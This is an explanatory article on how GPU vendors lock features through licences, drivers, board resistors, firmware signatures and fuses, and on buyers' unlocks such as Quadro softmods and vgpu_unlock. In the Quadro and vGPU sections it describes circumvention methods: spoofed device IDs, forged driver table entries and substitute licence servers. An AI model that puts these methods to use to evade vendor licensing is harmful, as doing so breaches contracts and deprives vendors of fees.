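# GPU feature locks and how buyers removed them, from Quadro softmods to Lite Hash Rate

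## Why vendors switch off features, and where the switch can sit

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip built to do the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Video games were its first large market. Engineers now also use GPUs to run simulations, miners to earn cryptocurrency, and AI companies to train and run models. Designing such a chip is expensive, so companies like Nvidia and AMD sell one design to several kinds of buyer, under different names and at very different prices. The cheaper products do less, either because their hardware can't do more or because the vendor has restricted it. A feature lock is a restriction on something the chip could physically do. An unlock is the removal of all or part of such a lock without the vendor's consent.

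### One die, several products

A die is the piece of silicon that forms a chip. Nvidia's GH100 die, used in its H100 data-centre accelerators, has 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), blocks of arithmetic units that are the closest thing on a GPU to processor cores. No H100 uses all of them. According to Nvidia's launch figures (2022), the version for its own server socket has 132 working SMs and the plug-in card has 114. Both have five stacks of memory, although the die has controllers for six. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that each product across Nvidia's range uses only a subset of what its die contains. One die can also serve both gamers and professionals. The GB202 die has 192 SMs, and according to *Blackwell*, Chips and Cheese's analysis of the design, Nvidia leaves 188 of them on in the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card and 170 in the RTX 5090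 gaming card.

Manufacturing defects are one reason vendors switch off features. The expected number of defects on a die is the defect density multiplied by the area, λ₀ = D₀A. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) calculates about 1.05 defects per die for a large accelerator at 0.15 defects per square centimetre. The share of dies with no defects is (α/(α + λ₀)) raised to the power α, where α describes how unevenly defects are spread from chip to chip. If α is 2, only 43% of the dies are perfect, and a vendor that sold only those would throw away more than half of its output. Vendors instead test each die, permanently disable the bad units (floorsweeping) and sort the dies into products by what still works (binning). *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) reports that on the H200, which uses the GH100 die, the disabled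 SMs sit in different places on different dies. The surviving SMs get new consecutive numbers, which hides the gaps from software.

In deliberate restriction, by contrast, the vendor disables hardware that works. A single product can involve both practices. If a large die has about one defect on average, defects alone cannot account for the 30 disabled SMs in the plug-in H100, and many of those SMs probably work. Nvidia may have turned them off to make every card of that model equal, to limit power, or to differentiate it from the more expensive version.

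Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a vendor disabled a working feature or a defective one. Intel's 486SX processor of 1991 had no working floating-point unit, unlike the 486DX, and according to a popular story the SX chips were DX chips in which that unit had failed. OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* questions this story because of the dates. The DX shipped in volume from late 1989, and for the first 18 months, when faulty units should have been most common, there was no SX to sell them as. A more plausible account is that the DX design always included a way to disable the unit after production, and that Intel used it. This account comes from someone who claims to have worked on the 486, and it has not been officially confirmed. The difference matters to anyone attempting an unlock, because a deliberately disabled unit will work once it is turned back on, while a defective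 one may return wrong results or crash the machine.

### Why damaging a working product can pay

Economists usually call deliberately restricted products "damaged goods", a name that comes from *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996). A manufacturer damages some of its output to charge different buyers different prices. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) opens with a DVD player that Sharp sold in America. The player could handle European discs, but the remote control's plastic cover hid the button for this feature, which Sharp openly offered on another model. Owners of the restricted player cut a hole in the cover to reach the button.

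Suppose a vendor can make a card for $200, and that switching off a feature costs and saves nothing. Two groups might buy:

| | Number of buyers | Worth of the full card to each | Worth of the cut card to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 100 | $2,000 | $600 |
| Gamers | 300 | $500 | $450 |

If the vendor sells only the full card, its best price is $2,000. Only professionals buy at that price, and the profit is $180,000. At $500 gamers would buy too, but the profit would fall to $120,000. Suppose the vendor also sells the cut card at $450. That card is worth $150 more than its price to a professional, so the vendor must lower the full card's price to $1,850 to offer professionals an equally good deal. The vendor then earns $165,000 from professionals and $75,000 from gamers, for a total of $240,000.

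The gain depends on which buyers the cut hurts. If the cut card kept nine tenths of its value for both groups, professionals would value it at $1,800, the vendor could charge no more than $650 for the full card, and profit would fall to $120,000. McAfee proves that offering both versions raises profit if (λ(v) − c)/(v − c) falls as v rises, for values of v near the price the vendor would charge for the full product alone. Here v is the full product's value to a buyer, λ(v) is the cut product's value to the same buyer, and c is the cost of making either. In the original example, the ratio is 0.83 for gamers and 0.22 for professionals. If the cut lowers every buyer's value by the same proportion, offering a cut version never raises profit. Vendors therefore look for features to cut that professionals need and gamers would hardly miss.

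Deneckere and McAfee also point out that the practice may leave some people better off and nobody worse off. It does in this example, because professionals pay $150 less than they otherwise would and gamers get a card at a price they accept. This would not hold with 1,000 gamers, because a vendor without a cut version would sell the full card to everyone at $500.

In the same example, a professional who buys the cut card and restores the feature saves $1,400, and the vendor loses $1,400 of profit. After 43 such unlocks, the vendor would have made more by never offering the cut card. Gamers who unlock their cards don't reduce the vendor's profit, because none of them would have paid $1,850. A commercial lock can therefore stay profitable even if many buyers remove it, provided that for most professionals the expense, trouble and risk of removing it outweigh the price gap.

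### From licence terms to missing parts

A vendor can lock a feature in seven places, here called enforcement layers. They range from a clause in a contract to leaving out the hardware.

A vendor can put a restriction in its licence terms, as Nvidia did to keep gaming cards out of data centres. Around New Year 2018, it added a clause to the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers saying the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) gave the price of a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti as $699 and that of a Tesla V100, the data centre card, as over $9,000. The V100 was far faster, but a technician at a medical research facility told the publication that much of the work there did not need its precision. Nvidia said it added the clause because GeForce cards were not designed for round-the-clock use in crowded racks. It also said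 that it did not intend to prohibit research below data centre scale and would handle breaches case by case, but it did not precisely define a data centre.

The clause is still in the GeForce licence that Nvidia publishes, but it covers only the software. Nvidia sells the card outright under separate terms, so the owner may install it in a data centre but may not run the driver there, and the card is of little use without the driver. A breach ends the licence automatically, but the clause creates no technical barrier. The buyer has full control of the card after the sale, and needs only to be willing to break a contract and have some confidence that Nvidia will not notice or sue. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a cloud startup asked why other firms openly rented out GeForce servers. The reply confirmed that such use violates the licence.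 This kind of limit probably works best against large server makers and cloud companies, which have lawyers and a supply relationship to protect, and worst against small hosting firms.

The driver is the vendor's software that runs on the host computer and operates the card. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on memory attacks, describes how the driver's core runs with the operating system's highest privileges and mediates between programs and the GPU. A typical driver lock checks the device ID, the number that identifies the product to the computer, and withholds a function if the ID belongs to a cheaper model. Because the buyer owns the computer, they can defeat the lock if they have the skill to find and change the check, or a way to supply a false ID. The vendor can respond with a new driver version, but the buyer can keep the old one for as long as it still works.

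Board straps are resistor settings that the GPU reads just after a reset. According to envytools' *PSTRAPS*, part of a volunteer project that documents Nvidia hardware, the same GPU is used on many different boards, and the resistors record which memory and other parts surround it. On many Nvidia chips they also set the last few bits of the device ID, according to envytools' *GPU chips*. An owner can change the straps with a soldering iron, a steady hand and knowledge of the right component. Softpedia reported one such modification, which turned a GeForce GTX 690 into a Quadro K5000, a professional card that cost almost $1,000 more.

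The VBIOS is the card's start-up firmware, stored in a memory chip on the board. Start-up code inside the GPU reads it before the driver loads, and the driver reads it again later, according to *VBIOS* in the Linux kernel documentation. The owner also physically controls that chip. If nothing verifies its contents, an attacker who can write to it can install an altered image or one from a more expensive card. Nvidia's newer cards largely block this method. Their VBIOS includes a signed program that verifies other firmware after each reset, according to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* in the same documentation.

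A signature is a number that the vendor computes from a piece of code with a secret key. A chip with the matching public key can verify the number, and any change to the code makes the verification fail. In Nvidia's older design, a small security processor called Falcon verifies signatures inside the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how code in read-only memory verifies the most privileged firmware, which then verifies the rest. Since the Hopper generation of 2022, a dedicated security processor has started on its own at power-on and finished its secure boot before the driver loads. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the same documentation, this processor controls access to settings such as the mode for sharing a GPU among virtual machines.

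Signed firmware lets the vendor keep control of a card in someone else's building. To remove a limit, an attacker needs the secret key, a genuine signed image without the limit, or a flaw in the code or circuits that check the signature. Such flaws are not unusual. *Mjolnir* (2026) lists five published vulnerabilities in Caliptra, an open-source security core for data centre chips, including one that bypasses the authentication of firmware updates. It also lists 22 other security bugs that the maintainers fixed without a public identifier.

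Fuses are bits in the chip that the factory can write once. They can record which product a die became or permanently disable a unit. After the sale, neither the owner nor the vendor can restore a fuse to its original state, so an attacker must make the chip act on some other value, either through a flaw in whatever reads the fuse or by physically altering the silicon. A fuse's security can therefore depend on other parts of the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), for example, describes AMD server processors whose start-up code copies a secret fuse's contents into ordinary on-chip memory, where a separate latch has to protect them.

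In the extreme case, the vendor leaves the part out. Strictly speaking, this is not a lock, because the product physically cannot perform the function. Nvidia's GA100 die has no display engine, for example, and the H100 has no sixth memory stack to switch on. An attacker would have to add the missing hardware, which is conceivable for a component on the circuit board but hopeless for a circuit missing from the die.

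Vendors often use several layers together, and the strength of the lock depends on how they connect. An attacker must defeat both of two independent limits on the same function. But when a driver check relies on a device ID, which in turn depends on a resistor, defeating any one of the three is enough, so the lock is only as strong as the easiest one to defeat.

### Assessing a lock

A full unlock restores everything the lock withheld, at the speed the hardware would have had without the lock. A partial unlock restores only some of it. With Lite Hash Rate, the limiter Nvidia used in 2021 to cut Ethereum mining speed on GeForce RTX 30 cards, a partial unlock recovers a share of the lost speed. If the lock is a driver check, a partial unlock may work on only one driver version or operating system. The time from first sale to a public unlock can differ greatly between partial and full unlocks,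 so each needs its own date. Partial unlocks also cost the vendor money. In the example above, professionals were indifferent between the two cards, so each dollar of value a partial unlock adds to the cut card lowers the price the vendor can charge for the full card by a dollar.

Assessing a lock starts with what it restricts. A limit on one operation may leave another route to the same result, whereas a limit on memory or on the number of working units affects nearly everything. The next step is to identify the layer where the lock sits and what that layer relies on, which may be a court, the buyer's own computer, a resistor or a secret key.

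Buyers differ in how much they gain from removing the lock. A gamer in the example gains $50 and will not put much effort into it. A firm that needs a thousand cards could save $1.4 million, enough to hire specialists, but it also has more to lose in court.

Finally, locks differ in how easily a bypass that works on one card can be repeated on others. Soldering takes the same labour each time. A modified driver takes one person weeks to make, but everyone else can download it. A flaw in read-only start-up code is present in every chip made with that code, and the vendor cannot correct it in chips already sold. Defects in binned units differ from die to die, so a method that works on one card may fail on the next.

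## Turning GeForce cards into Quadro and Tesla cards

Nvidia has long sold the same graphics chips to gamers as GeForce and to users of design and animation software as Quadro, and it later added Tesla cards for computing. Around 2000, in the days of the GeForce2, the hardware site Guru3D listed only memory size, clock speed and device ID as differences between the GeForce and Quadro products. Resistors on the board set the device ID, and Nvidia's driver computed a capability code from it. Most professional 3D software used the OpenGL programming interface to draw images. The OpenGL part of the driver used the code to choose its optimisations, and it turned off some hardware functions, such as fast drawing of smoothed lines, on cards that were not Quadros.

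### From the soldering iron to SoftQuadro

In a forum post titled *Converting Geforce2 GTS Into the Powerful Quadro 2 Workstati*, Aurum urged GeForce owners to change a couple of resistors instead of paying three to four times as much for a professional card. Reputator, a member of the retro-computing forum VOGONS, later did the reverse because he owned a Quadro and wanted a GeForce 256 for benchmarks. He moved two resistors on the Quadro and one on a Quadro2 Pro, and the driver then treated both as GeForce cards.

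He tested both cards before and after changing the ID, at matched clock speeds. In the game Quake 3, the first card went from 27 to 31.1 frames per second and the second from 71.6 to 81.6, gains of about 15%. Performance in Doom 3, which he ran only on the second card, did not change, and the 3DMark scores barely moved. With the professional ID, the driver made the same chip slower in one OpenGL game. Another member guessed that the Quadro settings favoured image quality over speed, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

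Users in *converting GeForce to Quadro*, a thread on AnandTech's forum, reported that the conversion made design software much faster for professionals and enabled hardware drawing of lines and points, but did almost nothing for gamers. One recalled a website that had announced large gains from the conversion without mentioning that it had also installed a VBIOS with higher clock speeds. Another had destroyed a GeForce2 during a different modification by pressing slightly too hard with the soldering iron, which illustrates why most owners left their cards alone.

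SoftQuadro removed the need to solder. Alexey Nikolajchuk, who developed the tuning program RivaTuner under the name Unwinder, wrote a patch that made Nvidia's driver enable the professional functions on a GeForce. According to Warp2Search, students and professionals used it widely, and it slowed OpenGL games a little, much as Reputator's figures would suggest. In *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts*, a long thread on the electronics forum EEVblog, gnif (2013) wrote that the RivaTuner method instead used software to replace the strap values that the resistors had set in the GPU. Both accounts are probably right and describe different versions.

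Nvidia responded by adding countermeasures to its drivers. A participant in Reputator's discussion dated the first protection of the device ID to driver series 27, and said that RivaTuner users then needed an additional patch to remove it. Reputator had found that without the patch, changing the ID in RivaTuner changed only the card's name. gnif also claimed that drivers for earlier generations compared the resistor settings with the software settings and, if they differed, ran code designed to cause random faults. He offered no evidence, so this claim should carry little weight.

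The protection did not end the practice. Tech ARP's *NVIDIA GeForce To Quadro Soft-Mod Guide*, which De Maesschalck (2008) announced that May, put the price of a Quadro at two to five times that of its gaming counterpart. According to the guide, some applications gained nothing from the softmod. DV Hardware mentions one conversion that Tech ARP measured, from a GeForce 7950 GT to a Quadro FX 3500. A forum user who summarised the guide's results for SolidWorks, a mechanical design program, reported that the softmod improved performance by almost 300% and that a genuine Quadro was another 200% faster than the converted card. If that summary is accurate, the softmod unlocked only part of the Quadro's performance, and a firm that relied on SolidWorks still had a reason to buy the Quadro.

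### The GTX 690 that became a Quadro K5000

Owners of GeForce 400 cards, part of Nvidia's Fermi generation of 2010, found that they could also set a false ID by storing strap values that overrode the resistors in the memory chip that holds the VBIOS. gnif wrote that Nvidia quickly changed its drivers to read only the resistors. That account must be incomplete, because owners were still converting Fermi cards by software years later. The block seems to have taken full effect with the next generation, Kepler, which Nvidia sold as the GeForce 600 series from 2012.

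gnif owned a Kepler card, a GTX 690. It would drive three monitors as one desktop under Windows but not under Linux, where Nvidia reserved the function, called Mosaic, for Quadro cards. He first tried to make the Linux kernel report a different ID, but the driver ignored the kernel and queried the card directly. He then spent many hours on the software straps, which also failed. That left the resistors.

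Nvidia had also changed how the resistors set the card's ID. On older boards, each resistor set a single bit by pulling a line up or down. The Kepler chip measured an analogue value instead, so one resistor could encode a digit of the ID. gnif had no circuit diagram and worked out which parts mattered from the layout of the board. Changing two resistors made one of the card's two GPUs appear as a Quadro K5000, and Mosaic worked. He posted the result on EEVblog on 15 March 2013, after Nvidia, by his account, had deleted it from its own forum.

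He put the price difference at more than $1,000, while Hackaday (2013) put it at nearly $800. The cheaper card was also more powerful, since the K5000 had a single GPU clocked 25 to 30% slower. Broekhuijsen reported in *Tweaker Turns GeForce GTX 690 Into a Quadro K5000* that Nvidia had not responded, and that gnif was collecting donations for a second GTX 690 because finding the resistors for the other GPU was too risky to attempt on his only card.

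Once Nvidia relied only on the resistors, a download could no longer convert a card, and each owner had to solder. The work also varied from card to card. When gordan (2013), the thread's most persistent experimenter, applied the published change to a different GTX 690, the GPU could no longer read its own VBIOS. A workaround made the card usable, but its ID sometimes changed between boots, and gordan then had to reboot. People who bought one Asus GT 640 model hoping to convert it found that its board differed from the version in the instructions, and they could not locate the resistors.

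### What the new identity was worth

Most people in the thread wanted pass-through, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a physical graphics card. Nvidia's driver refused to run a GeForce in this way but allowed it for certain Quadro, Tesla and GRID cards. (GRID was the line for servers that supply graphics to many remote users.) Members of the thread reported these results:

| Original card | New identity | Reported result |
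|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 690, one GPU | Quadro K5000 | Mosaic under Linux |
| GeForce GTX 680 | GRID K2 | Several virtual machines shared the card |
| GeForce GTX 680 | Quadro K5000 | Pass-through, but no clear speed gain in any test |
| GeForce GTX 660 | Quadro K4000 | Pass-through, and faster than a genuine K4000 |
| GeForce GTS 450 | Quadro 2000 | Pass-through, but no gain in a professional graphics benchmark |
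| GeForce GTX 580 | Quadro 7000 | New name, but no pass-through |
| GeForce GTX Titan | Tesla K20Xm | Faster simulations, but disappointing single-precision speed |

The GTX 580 failed even after gordan successfully converted it to a Quadro 7000, because Nvidia did not support pass-through on that card either. The driver treats a converted card as the product it imitates, including any restrictions, so the choice of target matters as much as the conversion. By contrast, the GTX 660 converted to a K4000 could run in a virtual machine and kept the speed of the gaming card.

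With the GRID K2 identity, one member shared a GTX 680 among several virtual machines under VMware. Another used a converted card to run Grand Theft Auto IV on a server and play it on a 2007 MacBook. That member's employer had bought genuine GRID K2 cards for its engineering department, which depended on the servers every day. One case proves little, but the employer's willingness to pay for cards that a hobbyist imitated with a gaming card fits the pricing argument.

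A Quadro's speed in professional programs was much harder to get. In June 2013 gordan compared the converted GTS 450 with a genuine Quadro 2000 in SPECviewperf, a benchmark that imitates the graphics work of design and animation programs. The genuine card scored far higher, although the two had the same number of arithmetic units and the same amount of memory, and the GTS 450's clock was about 50% faster. The conversion had not raised the GTS 450's score, and installing the Quadro's VBIOS did not help. In a later test of the animation program Maya, the conversion raised scores by around 40%, but they were still far below the genuine card's.

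The thread never settled why. One member was sure that fuses inside the chip disabled the missing functions and that resistors could only reduce what the fuses allowed, but he gave no evidence when asked. gordan noticed that the Quadro's chip had a slightly different designation and suspected different silicon. Others blamed the driver. The cause matters in judging the lock, because a new driver could remove a driver check but could not restore a blown fuse. The measurements do show that the driver treated the converted card as a Quadro for pass-through, and that something other than the ID limited its speed in professional programs. In the days of SoftQuadro, changing a card's identity had also provided much of that speed.

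Modifying most cards also didn't restore the full speed of double-precision arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. Nobody in the thread had managed it on a GTX 780. On the Titan, Nvidia let any owner turn on full-speed double precision in the settings. One owner reported faster electromagnetic simulations after turning a Titan into a Tesla, but the published comparison had the setting off before the conversion and on after it, so the setting alone may explain the gain.

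Changing a card's ID could not remove the physical differences. Broekhuijsen pointed out that GeForce cards lacked the Quadro's error-correcting memory and that cores Nvidia had disabled stayed disabled. A GTX 580 also had only 1.5 to 3 GB of memory, compared with 6 GB on a Quadro 7000. Converted cards also came without the support that professionals pay for. If a design program misbehaves on a genuine Quadro, the buyer can expect Nvidia to deal with it, but the owner of a converted GeForce cannot.

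### Telling a real unlock from a change of name

gnif had found that software straps did nothing on Kepler cards. In November 2013 gordan got a little further with them, and the result was more misleading than a plain failure. The computer listed the card under its new device ID, and the professional driver loaded without complaint. But a diagnostic program that showed the ID set by the resistors still gave the old one, and the driver went by that. It handled the card as an ordinary GeForce and refused pass-through. A card with only part of its ID set in hardware had another symptom: its connection to the computer stayed at the oldest and slowest speed, whatever the card and the board could do.

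This was a cosmetic unlock, which changed the name but left the restriction in place. A functional unlock makes the withheld feature work. Many people posted screenshots of the new name as proof, but these don't show whether the feature works. Comparing the two IDs reveals the Kepler case, but the only general test is to use the feature, such as by starting the virtual machine or spreading one desktop over three monitors under Linux. One member who needed stereoscopic 3D output tested this way and offered the others a small program that checked whether the function was available.

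Speed is harder to judge than a feature that either works or doesn't. gordan ran the animation program 3ds Max on eleven cards and conversions, including a genuine Quadro 2000, and got about seven frames per second from every one. He concluded that the program was not using the graphics card for this work, while another member thought the CPU was the bottleneck. Either way, the test could not have detected an unlock, because the genuine Quadro performed about the same as the GeForce cards. A speed test can show whether a conversion worked only if genuine Quadros and unmodified GeForces perform differently on it.

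A change of driver alone can also raise benchmark scores by as much as many conversions promised. In *my softmod result*, a thread on Guru3D's forum, the owner of a genuine Quadro FX 3500 compared two driver versions. The newer one scored about 50% higher in SPECviewperf, but the two tied in a SolidWorks test that he had written himself. He accused Nvidia of cheating in the benchmark. A fair comparison therefore uses the same driver and clock speeds for the original card, the converted card and the genuine product, and includes the program that the buyer intends to run.

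### Maxwell and after

The resistor method appears to have ended with Maxwell, the generation after Kepler, whose first card was the GTX 750 Ti of early 2014. The best public evidence is from October 2016, when Gustavxerxes, another member of the EEVblog thread, removed the VBIOS memory chip from a GTX 750 Ti, traced the connections around it and changed the resistors that should have set the ID. The ID stayed the same, and with some values the computer had trouble starting. He also compared photographs of the card and its professional counterpart, the Quadro K2200. Both had resistors in the same positions, although under the Kepler scheme the two IDs would have required different ones.

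Nvidia had probably moved the ID, or the part of it that separated the two products, from the board into the chip, likely into fuses. The evidence for this is one person's test and some photographs, and Nvidia does not seem to have explained the change. But it fits what other owners found. During 2016 owners of the GTX 970, the GTX 980 and the Titan X asked in the thread for a working conversion, and none appeared. Some of the demand now came from the professionals the lock was aimed at. One owner, who was setting up a 3D studio, wanted the equivalent of four Quadro M6000 cards and offered to share the savings with whoever found a way.

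Kepler cards already sold remained convertible, because Nvidia could not change the resistors on them. For newer cards, people went back to giving the driver a false ID. By December 2020, members of the thread were running the driver in a virtual machine and having the host software supply the ID. krutav said that Windows then loaded the Quadro driver automatically and that SolidWorks, which checked only the ID, offered its advanced functions. A month later, another member tried this with an RTX 2080 Ti. The card appeared as a Quadro RTX 4000, but the SolidWorks menu he wanted remained unavailable. krutav also warned that a false ID was not enough for vGPU, Nvidia's licensed software for sharing one card among several virtual machines, because the driver used other means to determine whether a card could support it.

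## Running several virtual machines on one consumer card

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, called a guest, that runs as a program on a real one, the host. Pass-through gives one guest a whole graphics card, while Nvidia's vGPU software divides a card among several guests and gives each a fixed share of its memory. *vGPU_Unlock Wiki* (Shah, 2021) describes the market for vGPU as companies whose staff work on remote desktops. Each employee uses a light laptop while the design program runs on a server, where one large card serves many employees.

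### A list in the host and a timer in the guest

Nvidia sells its vGPU software separately from the cards, with different licences for single applications, office desktops and professional workstations. Companies buy a licence for each concurrent user, either permanently or by the year. In Nvidia's example, a firm with 500 users, 300 of them connected at once, needs 300 licences. If that firm unlocked gaming cards and also avoided the licences, Nvidia would lose the licence fees as well as the difference in card price.

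Two technical locks protect this business. The host's driver enables vGPU only on cards in its list of supported products, which for years meant certain Tesla and Quadro models. Each guest must also obtain a licence over the network when it starts and return it when it shuts down. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Client Licensing* (2024), an unlicensed guest first runs at full capability. After 20 minutes, the software caps it at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's interface for general computing. After 24 hours, the cap drops to three frames per second, CUDA stops working and some applications no longer run properly.

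For some uses, Nvidia relies on the contract alone to enforce licensing. When several people share one guest to run office applications, each needs a licence, but the software enforces only the first. In other cases, no guest ever contacts the licence server, and Nvidia's status tool shows the product as licensed anyway. Nvidia probably accepts this because its usual customers are companies with something to lose in a dispute. It also controls who gets the vGPU drivers by distributing them only through its enterprise portal, though Shah notes that anyone can apply there for a 90-day trial.

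### How vgpu_unlock worked

On 28 January 2021 Jonathan Johansson, posting as DualCoder in the EEVblog thread *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts*, announced that he had published code for running vGPU on consumer cards, but it did not work yet. Of the two background programs that manage vGPU on the host, one accepted a false device ID and the other crashed. He suspected that the kernel module, the driver's privileged core, was stopping early because it had detected an unsupported card. On 22 February he wrote in the same thread that he was struggling with the driver but making progress. Three days later krutav reported playing a game at 60 frames per second in a Windows virtual machine.

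The unlock worked on the GTX 1080, which had been on sale since 2016, so Nvidia's lock had lasted almost five years on that card. It was broken within a month of Johansson's first published attempt. A few members of the thread had earlier claimed private unlocks, and one had declined to release his, so the public unlock may not have been the first.

According to the project's notes, *vgpu_unlock* (2021), the two background programs read the card's device ID through the driver, and the tool replaces it with the ID of a supported card. The kernel module makes a more elaborate check. It reads two values from the card, uses one to find an entry in a table inside the driver, and uses the other as a key to verify and decrypt that entry. The decrypted entry contains a device ID, so the module was also checking which product the card was.

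Nvidia's encryption and signatures probably added to Johansson's work, but they could not protect the name from someone who controlled the host and had enough patience. The key that verifies this type of signature can also create one, and that key passed through the host's memory. The tool could therefore create an entry that named a supported card and passed every check. Signed firmware avoids this weakness because the public key in the chip cannot create signatures.

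This required no change to the card, unlike the resistor modifications of the Kepler years. The GTX 1080 uses the same die as the Tesla P4, which officially supports vGPU. On these older generations, the host's software also handled most of the sharing. Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization* describes how the host creates each virtual device on top of the single physical device that the card presents. Once the driver treated a GTX 1080 as a Tesla P4, nothing else on the card needed to be enabled. Johansson's early notes therefore limited the tool to cards whose die Nvidia also used in a Tesla with vGPU.

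### What users got

krutav ran his GTX 1080 as a Tesla P4 and gave one guest half of it. In SPECviewperf, the tests that used Microsoft's DirectX graphics interface ran at 10 to 60 frames per second, but every OpenGL test crashed. Shah later confirmed that OpenGL was unreliable in the workstation mode with newer drivers. Giving the guest a false Quadro identity fixed the speed but disabled CUDA. This was a partial unlock for professionals, because many of their programs depend on OpenGL.

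It did enable an anti-aliasing option in SolidWorks that another member had failed to enable on an RTX 2080 Ti using only a false ID. By then that member had announced that his SolidWorks was working, and he said he had solved the problem by buying a Quadro.

The false name also made the software misreport the card's memory. In *NVIDIA vGPU on Proxmox*, a widely copied guide for the Proxmox server system, PolloLoco tested an RTX 2080 Ti that the software treated as a Quadro RTX 6000. The host showed room for 24 guests with 1 GB of graphics memory each. The Quadro has 24 GB, but the 2080 Ti has only 11, so fewer than half of those guests could have run. Nvidia's driver required all guests on a card to have the same amount of memory, but an unlock tool let the owner set the amount for each guest.

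The licence timer was a separate lock, and Johansson's tool left it in place. After 20 minutes, krutav's guest dropped to 15 frames per second. In June 2021 he wrote in the EEVblog thread that he and others had found a way around the licence, though he recommended paying Nvidia. PolloLoco's guide now points readers to a substitute licence server. Both methods work because the guest and the licence server it contacts are on equipment the user runs.

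Few large companies were likely to adopt these unlocks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* reported that the tool worked only on Linux hosts with the KVM virtualisation software, which excluded VMware users. Shah's guide forbids use in production. krutav remarked that a licence cost more than his gaming PC and that a second graphics card was the practical answer for most people. This suggests that most users were hobbyists who would never have bought vGPU, so their unlocks cost Nvidia little.

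The unlock also needs continual maintenance. Each of PolloLoco's driver patches works with only one driver version, and by early 2025 the guide listed 13 releases in the two series Nvidia then supported. Nvidia dropped the Pascal generation and everything older from vGPU in version 17.0. Since then, even owners of a genuine Tesla P4 have had to patch the driver to run version 17.0 or later, or stay on the 16 series, which Nvidia planned to support until July 2026. An unlocked card can keep working after that, but without security fixes unless its owner finds a way to run newer drivers.

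### Why it stopped at Turing

In April 2021, Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck's *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* both listed the GA102, the Ampere die in the RTX 3080 and RTX 3090, among the chips the tool supported, and The FPS Review's *Hack Enables GPU Virtualization on Select NVIDIA GeForce Graphics Cards* named the RTX 3080. The project's records contradict these reports. A later version of the *vgpu_unlock* notes describes Ampere support as a work in progress, and in December 2021 Shah listed Ampere as unsupported.

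Notebookcheck credited its list to the project's GitHub page. Most likely, the code already contained a substitute ID for GA102 cards, and reporters took this as proof that the unlock worked on them. Shah reports that when the developers tried it, the host accepted the ID and they could assign a share of an RTX 3090 to a guest, but the guest crashed as soon as its graphics driver started.

| Generation | GeForce cards | vGPU unlock |
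|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | GTX 750, GTX 900 series | Most cards, but not the GTX 970 |
| Pascal | GTX 10 series | Yes |
| Turing | GTX 16 and RTX 20 series | Yes |
| Ampere | RTX 30 series | No, the guest crashed |
| Ada Lovelace | RTX 40 series | None known |
| Blackwell | RTX 50 series | None known |

With Ampere, Nvidia moved part of the sharing into the hardware. The professional cards use SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical device appear to the host as many virtual ones. The host builds each guest's share on one of these virtual devices. Giving the driver a false ID does not let it create virtual devices that the card does not present. Ampere cards went on sale in September 2020, before Johansson published anything, so the change cannot have been a response to his tool. Shah mentions better performance as a benefit.

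It is less clear how Nvidia keeps SR-IOV off the GeForce cards. The RTX A6000, a professional card with vGPU, uses the same GA102 die as the RTX 3090, so the circuits probably exist in both. Shah thought the VBIOS most likely disabled them. In *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?*, a forum user recalled, without citing a source, that Nvidia had fused the feature off on the die. In another thread, *Does mobile version of A5000 support vGPU?*, Nvidia's configuration tool would not switch a laptop version of a professional card into the mode needed for vGPU. This does not settle the question either, because the tool may only have checked the device ID.

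Signed firmware does not explain the change by itself. TechPowerUp dates Nvidia's VBIOS signature checks to Maxwell, but vGPU unlocks worked on Maxwell, Pascal and Turing because they did not modify the firmware. The signatures matter more from Ampere onwards if the switch for SR-IOV is in the VBIOS. TechPowerUp reported that hobbyists' tools could bypass the signature check only up to Turing, so an Ampere owner who knew exactly what to change would still have needed a way to make the card accept the altered image. If the switch is a fuse, an altered image would not have been enough even if the card accepted it.

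No public unlock seems to exist for any GeForce generation after Turing. PolloLoco's guide, in a copy last updated in September 2025, still warned that RTX 30 and 40 cards would not work. The old method was still in use on older chips that month. *CMP 40HX在PVE9.0配置vGPU*, a Chinese guide, includes logs of vGPU running on a Turing card that Nvidia had sold for mining. There is little evidence from 2026, so someone may have unlocked a newer card privately or without attracting much notice.

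### Nvidia allows pass-through

While Johansson's tool was spreading, Nvidia dropped its block on GeForce pass-through, which owners had long bypassed by hiding the virtual machine from the driver. Driver 465.89, released on 30 March 2021, officially allowed a Windows guest on a Linux host to use a GeForce card, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*. Nvidia's announcement, quoted in *GeForce GPU Passthrough for Windows Virtual Machine* (JeGX, 2021), mentioned Linux users who wanted to play Windows games and developers who wanted to test on both systems.

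On a mailing list for people who already used GPU pass-through, someone asked what Nvidia's beta support added. Kozicki (2021), in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, answered that Nvidia had now committed to pass-through and that users no longer needed the setting that hid the virtual machine. In the same discussion, Kővágó (2021) reported that he had removed his workaround that day and that a GTX 980 ran without it. People also no longer needed to solder a GeForce into a Quadro just for pass-through, at least on cards that the new driver supported.

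Nvidia still limited GeForce pass-through to one virtual machine, the restriction that mattered to its business customers. According to its FAQ, which TechPowerUp reproduced, sharing a card among several virtual machines required a Tesla, Quadro or RTX enterprise product.

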